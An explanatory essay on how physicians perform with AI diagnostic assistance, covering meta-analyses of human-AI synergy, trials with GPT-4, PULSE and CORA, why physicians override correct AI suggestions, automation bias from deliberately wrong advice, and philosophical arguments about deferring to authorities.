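In the kidney trial, GPT-5's suggestions raised physicians' accuracy by about 20 points to 57.5%, which was still about 20 points below GPT-5's own accuracy. The gain over physicians without AI matters to a hospital that will always have a physician make the diagnosis, but the comparison with AI alone is more relevant to someone asking whose diagnosis is more likely to be right when the two disagree.

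*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes human augmentation, in which people do better with AI than without it, from human–AI synergy, in which the combination does better than either people or AI alone. Synergy is much harder to achieve because the combination must beat whichever of the two is better, so an AI can help every physician who uses it without producing synergy.

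A meta-analysis statistically pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, which were reported in 74 papers selected from 5,126 screened. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged well beyond medicine, and the participants included doctors, students and online workers.

The researchers compared these different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. For example, if people alone average 60 points on a test, people with AI average 65, and the spread in each group is 10, *g* is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

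People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on the language people use about AI, reports that people did better with AI than without it in 85% of studies. The comparison with the better of the two slightly underrates people with AI, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be higher partly by luck.

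The average loss of 0.23 combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with a *g* of 0.46 (interval 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54 (interval 0.37 to 0.71), but people in those same experiments did 0.74 better with the AI than without it. By these averages, the combination was a little under 60% of the way from people alone to AI alone. This calculation is crude because the averages come from very different tasks, but the result is close to what physicians achieved in most rows of the table.

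Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They point to experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which an AI was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI alone. These results fit the suggestion well but do not prove it, since the tasks differ in many other ways.

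The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination was worse than the better of the two by 0.27 (interval 0.10 to 0.44). When they created something, such as text or an image, it was better by 0.19, though the interval from −0.09 to 0.48 includes zero. Diagnosis is closer to choosing and writing a management plan is closer to creating, so these averages fit the results of the two GPT-4 trials. They may also help explain the good ratings for the revised end-of-life explanations.

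This meta-analysis provides limited evidence about physicians using language models. It covers studies published from January 2020 to June 2023, before any of the trials in the table. According to Medical Economics, at least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. The results also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular combination of human and AI. The researchers estimated that about 98% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance.

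In more than 95% of the combinations, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. The finding therefore applies mostly to that arrangement, and other ways of combining people and AI might do better. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) includes zero.

People in these experiments may also have had too little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) re-examined the 74 papers and found that most of the studies lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Synergy was somewhat higher in the studies that gave this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people got feedback and with negative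 synergy when they did not. Studies with and without feedback may differ in other ways, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

### Pooled results from medicine

A 2025 review by Liu and colleagues covered 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Medical Economics quotes its conclusion that the teams did not outperform "medical AI alone", nor the better of clinicians and AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes the same review more favorably, as showing that AI generally improved clinicians' performance but that teams beat both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. The two accounts are compatible, but only the second mentions that AI helped clinicians, so a reader who saw only the first could easily conclude that AI had been useless to them.

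Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten published studies of language models that met their criteria. Only two could be pooled for accuracy at diagnosis or interpretation. In these, clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without one, but the interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74. That range includes both a large drop in accuracy and an impossibly large gain, so the estimate is almost no evidence of whether the models helped or hurt.

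The pooled result for scores on diagnosis and management looks firmer, though it also comes from only two studies. Clinicians with a model scored 4.88 points higher, with an interval from 0.65 to 9.12. This gain is between the 2 and 6.5 points found in the two GPT-4 trials. Wang and colleagues also estimated where the result of a new study would fall, and this prediction interval runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. The average effect in these studies was probably positive, but two studies cannot show how much the effect would vary in other hospitals or with other models.

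Wang and colleagues found that, in the studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians using a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. Their search ended in June 2025, so they missed the kidney and orthopedic studies, which both used stronger models than GPT-4 and reported much larger gains for physicians.

Chen, Wu and colleagues published another meta-analysis in 2026, on diagnosis and triage. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, summarize it together with Wang and colleagues' paper. On several measures of diagnosis, clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one, but the benefit varied with the model, the cases and the study design. They also warn of a substantial risk of publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results may not have been published. Such bias would probably exaggerate how much the models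 help clinicians. It could have less effect on the gap between assisted physicians and AI alone, which researchers often report as a secondary result.

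## Why correct suggestions did not reach the final answer

For an AI's correct diagnosis to raise a physician's score, the physician has to consult the AI, tell it enough about the case, get the right diagnosis back, believe it and write it down. The popular explanation of the 2023 GPT-4 trial is that physicians got the right diagnosis and didn't believe it. Adam Rodman, who looked through the chat logs after the trial, told the New York Times, "They didn't listen to AI when AI told them things they didn't agree with." Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error at Erasmus Medical Center and had no part in the trial, said this made sense because people are generally overconfident when they think they are right.

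Goh and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4 gave a physician the right diagnosis or how often the physician then overrode it, so the published paper has no figure to support Rodman's account that physicians rejected good answers. They suggest instead that GPT-4's answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, so physicians may have received worse answers than the researchers did. Under this explanation, physicians often never saw a good answer. Each explanation could be true of some cases. Rodman probably did see physicians reject good advice, but we can't tell from his remark how common this was, and GPT-4 was presumably wrong in some of the disagreements he read.

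### What physicians asked

Jonathan Chen, who also read the logs, told the same newspaper that physicians were using GPT-4 like a search engine, asking, for example, whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. He said only a fraction of them realized they could paste in the whole case and ask for a complete answer.

In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) used the logs from both GPT-4 trials to sort cases by how much of the vignette the physician had given to GPT-4: all of it, pasted sections, a summary in the physician's own words, or only a short query. The logs covered 95 scored cases from 22 physicians in the diagnosis trial and 158 from 42 physicians in the management trial. Pasting the whole case and typing short queries were the two most common approaches. The researchers had expected physicians who supplied more of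 the case to score higher, but no approach was associated with higher scores in either trial.

This is only weak evidence against Chen's explanation, because physicians chose their own approach. In interviews, physicians told Siden and colleagues that they often typed short queries when they already had a clear idea of the answer and needed only a fact or two. If physicians pasted in the cases that puzzled them and typed short queries for the ones they had nearly solved, pasting could have helped a lot without producing higher scores.

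Some of the 22 interviewed physicians had other reasons for limiting their use of ChatGPT. One assumed that a whole case would overwhelm it. Another did not want to feel that they were "outsourcing" all of their thinking. Several who had never used a chatbot learned during the exercise that it could accept long passages of text. Physicians in another GPT-4 trial, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, also varied in how they used the model for a chest-pain case. Many pasted in the vignette or the question, and others asked about treatment guidelines.

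Physicians rarely skipped GPT-4 in the diagnostic trial. In four of the six cases, one or two physicians did not use it, for a total of four to eight of the 95 case attempts. Even if skipping it lowered each of those scores by 18 points, the full gap between GPT-4's median score and that of physicians without it, the average across all 95 attempts would fall by at most about 1.5 points, whereas assisted physicians finished 16 points behind GPT-4. Skipping was more common in the management trial, where two to five physicians did not use GPT-4 on each case, yet assisted physicians roughly matched GPT-4 there.

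No one has yet used the logs to measure how often GPT-4 suggested the correct diagnosis but the physician's final answer left it out. Siden and colleagues did not check GPT-4's replies for accuracy, but someone could mark the saved replies that contained the correct diagnosis and see whether the final answer included it. This would not show how often GPT-4 changed a physician's mind, because physicians in that trial never recorded a diagnosis before using it.

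### What the model answered

A physician's prompt can pass on the physician's mistake to the AI. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, simulated this with 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They first asked each model for a diagnosis from the case alone. They then added notes from an imaginary clinician whose list of possible diagnoses left out the correct one, and told the model to do its own analysis.

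GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, listed the correct diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often when given the misleading notes. The average loss across 21 versions of eight models was 5.4 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Notes containing the correct diagnosis helped all 21 versions, by an average of 20.4 points, but some of that gain came from models repeating what the clinician had written.

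So a physician in 2023 who typed in a wrong hunch could have received a worse answer than the researchers did and then taken GPT-4's agreement as confirmation. GPT-4 is older than every model Lopez and colleagues tested, and it may have been at least as easy to steer as GPT-4o. The effect should be smaller with current models. We also don't know how many physicians stated a hunch, and the simulated notes were fuller than what a hurried physician would be likely to type.

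This was much less of a problem in the study of AMIE, because the researchers supplied both the case and the first question. But differences in the prompts could still explain part of AMIE's lead over the physicians using it. For the AI-alone score, McDuff and colleagues told AMIE to try to cover many unique possibilities. The question they suggested to physicians lacked that instruction, and the interface added one to keep paragraphs to 100 words. A physician may therefore not have seen every diagnosis on the list used for the AI-alone score.

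### When physicians saw the right answer and kept their own

Measuring rejection directly requires the physician's first diagnosis, the AI's diagnosis and the physician's final one. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) recorded all three for 82 reports of rare hormonal diseases. Its AI, PULSE, combines a language model trained on medical reasoning with a search of the medical literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then read PULSE's output and diagnosed it again. They did not have to write prompts and were scored only on the diagnoses they named, so poor questions or brief notes could not have lowered their scores.

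PULSE's first choice was right in 47 of the 82 cases (57.3%). The specialists were right in 34.6% of cases on average before they saw its output, and in 47.6% to 56.1% afterwards.

Each specialist corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their first errors, but PULSE was also wrong in many of those cases. PULSE was correct in 47 cases, and each specialist finished with the right diagnosis in 37 to 43 of them, so only four to ten correct suggestions did not reach the final answer. By comparison, a specialist with the average number of first errors, about 54, would have corrected 19 to 25 of them, so correct suggestions evidently reached the final answer much more often than not.

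In the 35 cases that PULSE got wrong, no specialist finished with the right diagnosis more than three times. These few successes did little to offset the correct advice the specialists rejected, so they scored lower than PULSE.

Rejection was more common in the study of rare orthopedic diseases. According to *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, physicians went from wrong to right in 435 of their 1,680 attempts, stayed wrong in 437, and never went from right to wrong. The model had named the right disease in 36 of the 40 cases. With 42 physicians, the four cases it missed can account for at most 168 of the attempts that stayed wrong. In at least 269 attempts, the physician had seen the right answer and still gave a wrong one.

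These counts also give a range for how often physicians took a correct suggestion when their first answer was wrong. If the model's suggestions prompted all 435 corrections, physicians did so between 50% and 62% of the time, depending on how many of their first errors were on the four cases the model missed. In a dermatology study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the equivalent figure was 64%.

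### How much weight radiologists give to an AI

Physicians can also move toward an AI's answer without adopting it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this shift in 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays and stated the probability that each of several abnormalities was present. In some readings, the radiologists also saw probabilities from an AI, which was an image classifier, not a language model. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

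Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, so they were not ignoring the AI. But their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their accuracy slightly.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers compared readings of the same X-ray by the same radiologist with and without the AI. Their standard was Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose that a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 20%, and that the AI's result is 16 times as likely if the abnormality is present as it is if it is absent. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the correct calculation and the typical radiologist's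 compare as follows:

- Correct: 0.25 × 16 = 4, a probability of 80%.
- Typical radiologist: 0.25^0.88 × 16^0.26 ≈ 0.61, a probability of 38%.

The exponents are Agarwal and colleagues' estimates of how much weight the radiologists gave each source of evidence. A weight of 1 means they counted the evidence in full, and 0 means they ignored it. They gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI only 0.26, an underweighting that the researchers call automation neglect.

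If giving the AI too little weight were the radiologists' only mistake, the AI would still have helped, because moving too little in the right direction is better than not moving. But they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both come from the same X-ray. If most of the AI's evidence is a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, and the rest only doubles the odds, then the odds should rise from 0.25 to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. The typical radiologist still goes to 38%, which is too high, despite giving the AI so little weight.

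In the experiment, the AI made the radiologists more accurate when it confidently predicted that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them. Automation neglect alone cannot produce this pattern, but the two mistakes together can. Telling physicians to give the AI's predictions more weight would not correct the second mistake.

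The radiologists had enough information about the AI. They had read how its accuracy compared with that of radiologists and had seen its output for 50 example patients. In a survey afterwards, only 16% described it as inaccurate. Some could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no significant difference.

A bare probability is quite different from a chatbot's reply, which names a disease and argues for it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) partially checks whether this difference matters, because its AI gave qualitative recommendations. It found that people also gave this advice too little weight relative to their own first assessment, although the AI was often more accurate.

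### Why physicians hold to their own diagnosis

One possible reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues compare their result with experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), in which people who watched an algorithm and a person make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm faster. A physician who has caught a chatbot in one bad error could react the same way. But physicians might give just as little weight to a second opinion from a colleague. To tell the difference, researchers would have to present the same suggestion to some physicians as an AI's and to others as a person's. The GPT-4 trial, the PULSE study and the radiology experiment did not do this, so none of them is good evidence that physicians discount advice because it comes from a machine.

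Rodman and Zwaan favor the explanation that physicians become attached to their first diagnosis. If they are right, physicians who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer should be harder to persuade than those who see it from the start. Huang and colleagues also had three junior specialists and three residents use PULSE from the start, with its output beside the case. These physicians were wrong where PULSE was right in 7.3% to 24.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% to 12.2% for the specialists who had diagnosed the case first. If anything, this is the opposite of what attachment would produce, although the groups were small and included different people, and the researchers do not describe assigning them at random.

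The interviews best fit a more ordinary explanation, that physicians sometimes lacked the knowledge to recognize a correct suggestion. *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (Kerman, Siden and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 physicians who had just used GPT-4 on three cases. They described checking its output against their own knowledge and experience, and said they trusted it less when it gave no references. This is a sensible way to catch nonsense, but a physician who has missed a diagnosis often knows little about the disease, so the check is least reliable for the suggestions that would help most. References might make up for some of that missing knowledge. In the dermatology study, physicians took correct advice far more often when it came with a supporting citation, though citations also made incorrect advice harder to resist.

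Experts may resist the AI's suggestions more because they have more knowledge to judge them against. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of an AI that classifies images of the ear, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 65.8% of the cases where it conflicted with theirs, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents. When the professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final diagnosis was wrong in 15 of 26 cases. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians who were not radiologists depended more on the AI than radiologists did, and its errors misled them more.

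The orthopedic study suggests the opposite. By the same arithmetic, applied to each group separately, senior physicians took a correct suggestion between 60% and 79% of the time when they needed it, and mid-career physicians between 46% and 56%. Perhaps the senior physicians found it easier to recognize the right disease once they saw its name. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither a radiologist's experience nor their accuracy without AI reliably predicts how much they gain from it, though radiologists with a better idea of their own accuracy do gain more. Experts are also right more often and so have better grounds for rejecting advice, which means a lower acceptance rate alone does not show that they are more stubborn.

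Physicians may resist AI suggestions less in everyday practice than in experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that disagreement between radiologists and a hospital AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs fell sharply after the AI came into use. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have become too ready to accept its answers. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They would often have reached the same diagnosis without the list, so this figure is weak evidence of how many of them the AI persuaded.

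### What physicians wrote down

A physician in the 2023 trial could accept GPT-4's diagnosis and still lose points by leaving out the reasons for it. On the 19-point scale, the median score of physicians using GPT-4 was three points below that of GPT-4 alone. A physician could lose three points by leaving one box of findings empty and another half finished.

The 16-point gap in that trial could therefore have arisen even if physicians overrode GPT-4 very few times. Failure to consult GPT-4 explains at most about 1.5 points. The published data are not enough to divide the rest precisely among narrow questions, poorer replies, rejected advice and incomplete answers. Incomplete answers probably account for a large part, since most of the points were for written findings. This fits the results for the final diagnosis alone, which were more favorable, though uncertain. Narrow questions probably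 mattered less than Chen thought, since physicians who pasted in the whole case did no better.

In the PULSE and orthopedic studies, nearly all of the loss came from physicians who saw a correct answer from the AI and gave a different one. Incomplete notes cannot explain the gaps, because only the diagnosis counted, and poor prompts cannot explain them either, because the researchers showed physicians the AI's answer. Rodman's explanation therefore has much better support in these later studies than in the trial he was describing.

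## When accepting the AI's answer beats overriding it

In the studies of rare hormonal and orthopedic diseases, physicians overrode many correct AI answers. That alone doesn't make overriding a mistake, because always accepting the AI's answer means losing the cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong. To know which policy is better, one has to count both kinds of loss.

### Counting the disagreements

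Let *a* be the share of a study's cases where the AI's answer and the physician's first answer, given before seeing the AI's, are both right. Let *b* be the share where only the AI is right, and *c* the share where only the physician is right. In the remaining cases both are wrong.

A physician who always accepts the AI's answer is right in *a* + *b* of cases. A physician who decides case by case keeps the answers that both got right, picks up some of the cases in *b* and holds on to some of those in *c*. The adoption rate is the share of *b* in which the physician switches to the AI's answer. The retention rate is the share of *c* in which the physician sticks with the right one. The two policies score as follows:

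- Always accepting: *a* + *b*
- Deciding case by case: *a* + (*b* × adoption rate) + (*c* × retention rate)

Subtracting one from the other, deciding case by case wins only if

*c* × retention rate > *b* × (1 − adoption rate)

The left side is what overriding saves, and the right side is what it loses. Overriding helps only if, among the overrides where just one of the two was right, the physician was right more than half the time. The formula leaves out the rare cases where a physician drops a right answer that the AI agreed with, or finds the right answer after both started out wrong.

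Average accuracy is not enough to apply this test. The AI's accuracy is *a* + *b* and the physician's is *a* + *c*, so comparing them gives *b* − *c* but not the size of either. Suppose the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100 and physicians are right in 70, with adoption and retention rates of 70%. If physicians are right only where the AI is also right, then *b* is 10 and *c* is 0. Deciding case by case gives 70 + 7 = 77 right answers, fewer than the 80 from always accepting the AI's answer. But if the AI and physicians tend to fail on different cases, both might be right in 50, with *b* at 30 and *c* at 20. With the same average scores and the same adoption and retention rates, deciding case by case then gives 50 + 21 + 14 = 85 right answers, more than the AI's 80.

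Overriding an AI can't correct more cases than the AI gets wrong. In a crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI's prediction, which was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. With the AI, the pathologists made the right diagnosis in 4,804 readings, including 477 that they had got wrong without it. They were wrong in the other 460, and in at least 340 of those they had been shown a correct prediction. By these counts, accepting every prediction would have raised accuracy from 91.3% to 97.7%.

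### The dermatology study

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues) includes enough counts to do the whole calculation. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, mostly on diagnosis and treatment. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and has a language model answer from the passages it finds. The model was Llama-4 Scout, whose weights are free to download. The physicians marked whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

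This produced 736 decisions. Physicians were right in 70.8% of them before seeing CORA's answer and in 82.6% afterwards. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The table groups the decisions by who was right at first. Its entries and the policy comparisons below are calculated from the published counts.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
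| Physician's first answer right | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician's first answer wrong | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

When only the AI was right, physicians adopted its answer in 110 of 171 decisions (64.3%). When only the physicians were right, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 (64.6%). Always accepting the AI's answer would therefore have produced 30 more correct decisions, since physicians would have gained the 61 correct AI answers they didn't adopt and lost the 31 correct answers they kept.

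The actual difference is 36, because physicians also made a few mistakes that the formula doesn't count. They changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, but the AI was wrong in only 17 of those cases. In the other six, the AI had picked the same right answer as the physician, who then changed it. The paper doesn't explain these six. They could be slips, or an unconvincing citation may have made the physician doubt a good answer.

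| Policy | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 521 | 70.8% |
| What the physicians did | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always accept the AI's answer | 644 | 87.5% |
| Always pick the right one of the two | 692 | 94.0% |

The physicians' confidence was some guide to when to override the AI. When only one of the two was right, it was the physician in 22% of cases (48 of 219). Among the cases where the physician overrode the AI, that share rose to 34% (31 of 92), still below the 50% at which overriding would match accepting the AI's answer.

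The physicians were also far from breaking even. Even if they had kept all 48 of the correct answers that only they had, overriding would still have lost 61 at their adoption rate. To come out ahead at their actual retention rate, they would have needed to adopt more than 82% of the AI's correct answers. Allowing for sampling error doesn't change the result. With both rates at the top of their 95% confidence intervals (71.4% for adoption and 78.4% for retention), overriding would save about 38 answers and lose about 49.

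But the choice of questions may have favored the AI. Chanda and colleagues used only the 45.5% of questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient. The questions also came from public collections that may have been in Llama-4 Scout's training data. On open-ended questions about recently published cases, CORA with the same model scored 62.2%. Physicians did not answer those questions, so it is unknown whether accepting the AI's answers would have been the better policy there too. With GPT-5 in place of Llama-4 Scout, CORA scored 80.5% on the same recent cases. A stronger model will usually have a larger *b* and a smaller *c*, so the dermatology result probably understates the case for accepting answers from the best current models.

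The result also agrees with the study of rare hormonal diseases, in which every specialist lost more right answers by overriding than they saved.

### Overriding only when the evidence looks weak

A physician might accept the AI's answer when its evidence looks good and override it otherwise. This strategy can be tested with data from the dermatology study, because physicians had rated the citations. The table covers the 219 decisions where only the physician or only the AI was right, split by whether the physician judged at least one citation supportive.

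| | Some citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | 121 | 50 |
| Physician adopted the AI's answer | 93 (76.9%) | 17 (34.0%) |
| Only the physician right | 23 | 25 |
| Physician retained own answer | 8 (34.8%) | 23 (92.0%) |
| Right answers from deciding case by case | 101 | 40 |
| Right answers from always accepting | 121 | 50 |

Accepting the AI's answer is the better choice in both columns, which is surprising in the second, where the physician sees no support for the answer. Without support, the AI's edge over the physician fell from about five to one to two to one, but that still favors accepting its answer.

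If physicians had followed the rule strictly, accepting supported answers and keeping their own otherwise, they would have been right in 121 + 25 = 146 of these decisions. That is slightly more than the 141 they got right, but far fewer than the 171 they would have gotten right by always accepting the AI's answer.

When the AI was wrong but its citation looked supportive, physicians in the first column gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues emphasize this result and rightly call it a safety risk. A passage can concern the right disease without establishing the answer, and physicians often failed to notice the difference. But physicians in the same column also overrode 28 correct AI answers, nearly twice as many. Warning physicians to be more suspicious of citations would reduce the first kind of error and probably increase the second.

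These numbers are small, and the ratings may be biased. Physicians rated the citations after seeing whether the AI agreed with them, so some may have marked a passage as unsupportive because they disliked the answer. If so, the second column partly reflects physicians' unwillingness to change their minds. A better experiment would vary the quality of the citations at random, as the researchers also recommend.

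### When some errors are worse than others

So far every error has counted the same. But someone might reasonably think it is worse for a physician to give up a right answer because of an AI than to miss a diagnosis unaided. The table shows the total harm in the dermatology study if an error caused by the AI counts as one, two, three or four ordinary errors. It leaves out the 44 decisions where the physician and the AI were both wrong at first, which add the same amount to every column.

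| Harm of an AI-caused error | Always accept | What the physicians did | Always keep the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 84 | 171 |
| 2 | 96 | 101 | 171 |
| 3 | 144 | 118 | 171 |
| 4 | 192 | 135 | 171 |

Always accepting the AI's answer is better than always ignoring it until an AI-caused error is about 3.6 times as harmful as an ordinary one (171 ÷ 48). Always accepting would also have prevented 67 more ordinary errors than these physicians did, including the six odd ones, but would have led to 31 more AI-caused errors. It is therefore better than what the physicians did only until an AI-caused error is a little more than twice as harmful as an ordinary one. Someone who considers an AI-caused error three times as harmful should still want physicians to have the AI, but not to accept all its answers.

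For any one patient, it is hard to justify treating an AI-caused error as much worse than an error the physician makes unaided. A patient with an undiagnosed melanoma is no better off because the physician missed it without help. A better argument is that the same model may give the same wrong answer to thousands of physicians, and if they all accept it, nobody is left to notice. AI-caused errors could also be more or less dangerous on average, but the dermatology study didn't rate them for harm. Legal responsibility may give a physician another reason to fear one kind of error more, without making it any worse for the patient.

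Differences between diseases probably matter more than who caused the error. Suppose a physician suspects melanoma, the AI calls the spot a harmless mole, and the AI is right in 78% of such disagreements, its share of the 219 decisions above. Suppose also that missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Among 100 such patients, skipping the biopsy misses 22 melanomas, for a harm of 220, while biopsying everyone causes 78 unnecessary biopsies, for a harm of 78. The physician should order the biopsy even though the AI is probably right. If the AI is the one that suspects melanoma, the physician has even more reason to order a biopsy. In both cases the physician should act on the more dangerous diagnosis, whoever proposed it.

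### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Physicians who get used to accepting an AI's answers may also accept wrong ones. The tendency to accept wrong advice from a machine is called automation bias, and researchers have measured it by giving clinicians wrong advice on purpose.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians using an AI that was not a language model. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. They read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI's predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had made systematically biased.

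According to Patient Safety Learning's 2023 summary of the trial, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions. Explaining how the model reached its predictions did not prevent the loss. If both effects held everywhere, showing clinicians the AI's predictions would raise their accuracy overall as long as fewer than about 28% of the predictions were biased in this way.

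A later trial tested whether training protects physicians from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. In mid-2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, with GPT-4o's suggestions available. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three vignettes. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but "identifiable by trained doctors".

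NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group used the AI's suggestions, which were optional. Physicians given unaltered suggestions had the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose suggestions contained planted errors. The adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

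These averages understate the effect of the planted errors, because three of the six suggestions were sound. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the physicians who received planted errors were right in only about 54% to 62% of the altered cases. Despite their training, they lost roughly a third of the diagnoses they should have got right. Still, always accepting the AI's answers in this trial would have been much worse than overriding some of them. If every planted error made the leading diagnosis wrong, a physician who accepted everything could have been right in at most half of the six cases.

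Overriding won because the researchers had made the AI wrong half the time. Such trials measure how physicians respond to an error, but they can't show how often physicians should override an AI in use, because the researchers choose the number of errors. Answering that also requires knowing how many cases only the physician gets right and how many only the real AI gets right. At the dermatology physicians' adoption and retention rates, overriding would win if there were more than 55 cases that only the physician got right for every 100 that only the AI got right, but their study had 28.

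The danger is greater when errors are concentrated in one kind of patient. A model can be much better than physicians overall but worse for, say, very old patients. A hospital relying on pooled counts would then accept answers that physicians should override. To detect this, it would need separate counts for each large group of patients. Physicians may not notice the problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that Jabbour and colleagues concluded clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI.

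The same article quotes an editorial by Rohan Khera and colleagues, who called the results concerning and expected time pressure to make such errors worse. But they added that where a model performs well, "such automation bias may result in patient benefit". If a physician can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, rejecting more of the bad ones means rejecting more of the good ones too. When the AI is usually right, this would probably add more errors than it prevents.

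### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers have debated much the same choice for decades, mostly about human experts. Some argue that an authority's answer should replace a person's own reasons, while others argue that the person should weigh the two together.

The dermatology physicians followed almost exactly the procedure that the philosopher Joseph Raz criticized in 1988, in an argument quoted in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018). Suppose you are wrong more often than an authority on some kind of question. You make up your own mind first, then give the authority's view some extra weight where it disagrees. In cases where the extra weight changes your mind, you make mistakes only as often as the authority does, but in the rest you keep making them at your old, higher rate. Raz concluded that you can match the authority only by letting its judgment replace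 yours altogether, which philosophers call preemption.

Raz was writing about political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied his idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Anne Baril's review of the book explains that Zagzebski thinks we should defer when we conscientiously judge that believing the authority will serve us better than working the matter out ourselves. She counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, as well as people. We can still remember the reasons that the authority's judgment replaces. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light, where we may still be in a hurry but don't weigh our hurry against the law.

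She also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats learn to bet on green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to bet on green only about 75% of the time, and if they choose those occasions at random, they are right 62.5% of the time. Like these people, the physicians who overrode the AI had a better strategy available and didn't use it.

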